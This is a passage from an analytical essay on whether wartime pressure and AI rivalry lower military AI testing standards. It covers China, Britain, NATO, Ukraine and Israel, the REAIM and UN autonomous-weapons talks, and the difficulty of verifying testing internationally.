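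China's recent votes are similarly mixed. In December 2025 it abstained on a UN resolution about lethal autonomous weapons that 164 states supported. It was not among the ten states that opposed or abstained on a separate resolution about military AI in general, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). In the UN talks, China has joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the discussion cover only "lethal" systems.

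Chinese military writers seem to worry about many of the same problems as their American counterparts. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war, in which Chinese experts complained of poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. These experts don't decide which systems the army fields, however, and they may exaggerate the army's weaknesses to win funding for their research.

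Chinese military researchers have built a language model called ChatBIT on Llama, an American model that anyone can download. It is not publicly known what tests, if any, ChatBIT had to pass before any military use. American officials cite China more often than any other rival as a reason to move quickly, but there is too little public evidence to show whether its testing standards are lower than America's.

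### Britain and its allies

Britain is under less pressure than Ukraine and has written stricter rules, chiefly JSP 936, the defense ministry's directive on dependable AI. If such rules work as a brake, they should by now have delayed or stopped a project, but there seems to be no public example. The lack of one is only weak evidence that the rules don't work, because the ministry doesn't publish individual approvals and program managers may quietly drop projects they expect it to refuse.

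The pressure on NATO members is also growing. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors to weapons across the armed forces. NATO took only six months from setting out its requirements to buying a version of Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, a purchase it announced in April 2025. That may have been enough time to carefully test a product that American forces had used for years, but NATO released no test results.

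Companies from safer countries can also test their products in the war. The Dutch firm FIDUCIAL Defense field-tested an automated target acquisition system in Ukraine, according to United24 Media's *Dutch Company FIDUCIAL Defense Tests AI Drone Target Acquisition System in Ukraine*. This gives the firm realistic evidence that it could hardly get on a Dutch test range. But NATO armies could then end up buying systems tested mainly at a front where hitting targets matters more than avoiding mistakes.

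### War, money and leadership

The countries under the most pressure from rivals appear to have the lightest testing, but they are also at war, and war would change their standards even if no rival had any AI.

| Military | Rivalry in AI | Other pressures on testing | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Strong | Invasion; a slow and corrupt old system | Good on procedures, weaker on results |
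| Russia | Strong | Heavy losses; sanctions; very cheap drones | Weak, and largely from its enemy |
| Israel | Slight in Gaza | War; commanders' choices about acceptable error | Anonymous officers and an official denial |
| China | Strong | Few that are visible from outside | Very weak |
| Britain | Moderate | Budgets; dependence on allies' software | Good on rules, poor on their effects |

Ukraine relaxed its rules for ordinary weapons as well as AI. In 2023 the defense ministry decided to drop a climate test that took at least six months and was meant to show that a weapon would last ten years, because weapons were going straight into combat (Ostiller (2023), in *Defense Ministry to shorten process of domestic weapons reaching the front*). The March 2026 reform also made ammunition and explosives easier to buy. Some of the change would have made sense in peacetime too. Between 2014 and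 2020, the old system met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment, and government sources told CSIS that many long-running research projects served little purpose beyond corruption.

Technological rivalry explains part of what remains. Each side jams the other's drones, so each needs drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, and a side that waits a year for test results will have tested against last year's jammers. This race is real, but it mostly involves narrow guidance software.

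The race argument fits Israel poorly. Hamas had no AI system comparable to Lavender, so Israel was in no danger of falling behind. If the officers' account is right, commanders accepted a 10 percent error rate because they wanted many targets quickly in a war they had just entered.

A better test would be a country that competes in AI but is at peace with its rival. China fits that description but reveals too little. The United States also fits, and it has loosened some of its rules, but it did so just after a change of leadership, which could explain the decision as well as rivalry could. The United States also voted for the UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in 2025, although China was its rival in both years. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration is likely to be part of the explanation.

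The evidence that war lowers test standards is therefore much stronger than the evidence that competition in AI alone does. Officials who cite the race may still believe in it, and if they act on that belief, their militaries will test less whether or not their rivals do.

### What states have agreed

An agreement could relieve the pressure if each government trusted the others to keep testing. The broadest recent attempt was the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The summit recommended that governments assess the risks of military AI more thoroughly and document decisions so that people remain accountable for automated weapons. Only 35 of the 80 states represented signed the recommendations, and the United States and China did not (Ermert 2026, *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War*, heise online).

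The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules.

The conference ended on November 21 with a weaker result. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reported that under the draft at about 2 a.m. on the last night, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they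 were gone by 3:30 (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. But if Russia, China and the United States stayed out, the treaty would mainly bind countries that feel the least pressure to cut testing. Ukraine would still face Russian drones built without the treaty's limits.

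But a government under pressure can still support rules. Ukraine co-sponsored the 2025 UN resolution on military AI while it was approving new weapons within days. The resolution scheduled three days of informal discussions for June 2026, and it covers military AI in general, which is broad enough to include headquarters agents. The talks on autonomous weapons would probably exclude these agents, because they don't select and attack targets by themselves.

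### Why outsiders can't check test standards

Arms control has worked best for things inspectors can count, such as missile silos, and testing leaves nothing similar to count. Inspectors who took a drone apart could copy its software, but the owner could install a different version the next day.

Combat doesn't reveal much either. An autonomous weapon that works without a radio link may leave no operator's log or video, so investigators can struggle to tell whether a person chose the target, as Small Wars Journal points out. A government could blame a human operator for a machine's mistake, or the reverse.

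Even a government that wants to prove it tests carefully has reason to keep its results secret. Suppose its report shows that a targeting agent recognizes 95 percent of tanks in the open but only 40 percent of those under fresh branches. Publishing the report would reassure a rival about the government's standards, but it would also show the rival how to hide its tanks.

Some proposals try to get around this by sharing methods while keeping results secret. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, wants the United States to promote international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability instead of a total ban that adversaries might ignore. Ukraine's guidance test shows what states could publish: the distance, the type of target, the number of attempts and the passing score. Foreign experts could see from these details alone that three attempts are too few and that the scenario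 needs civilian vehicles. They still couldn't tell whether an army had run the test honestly or fielded the version that passed.

States could also share their experience of legal weapons reviews, as SIPRI has recommended. A reviewer could explain, without naming the weapon, how her office decides that a software update needs a new review. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged regional confidence-building measures, steps that make each side's behavior less alarming to the other. Participants at the REAIM summit hoped for agreement on a database of incidents involving military AI. The database would help testers most if states reported their own failures, though these are the incidents they would most like to hide.

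Such exchanges can't prove that a rival is testing, but they can sometimes encourage a country to keep testing without that proof. In one version of the two-army race described earlier, a country should keep testing unless it puts the chance that its rival has stopped above 40 percent. If talks between test engineers lowered its estimate from 50 percent to 30, it would have reason to continue. The talks wouldn't sway a government that expects to gain by cutting tests whatever its rival does, and that government could still send engineers to learn what the other side's weapons can't do.
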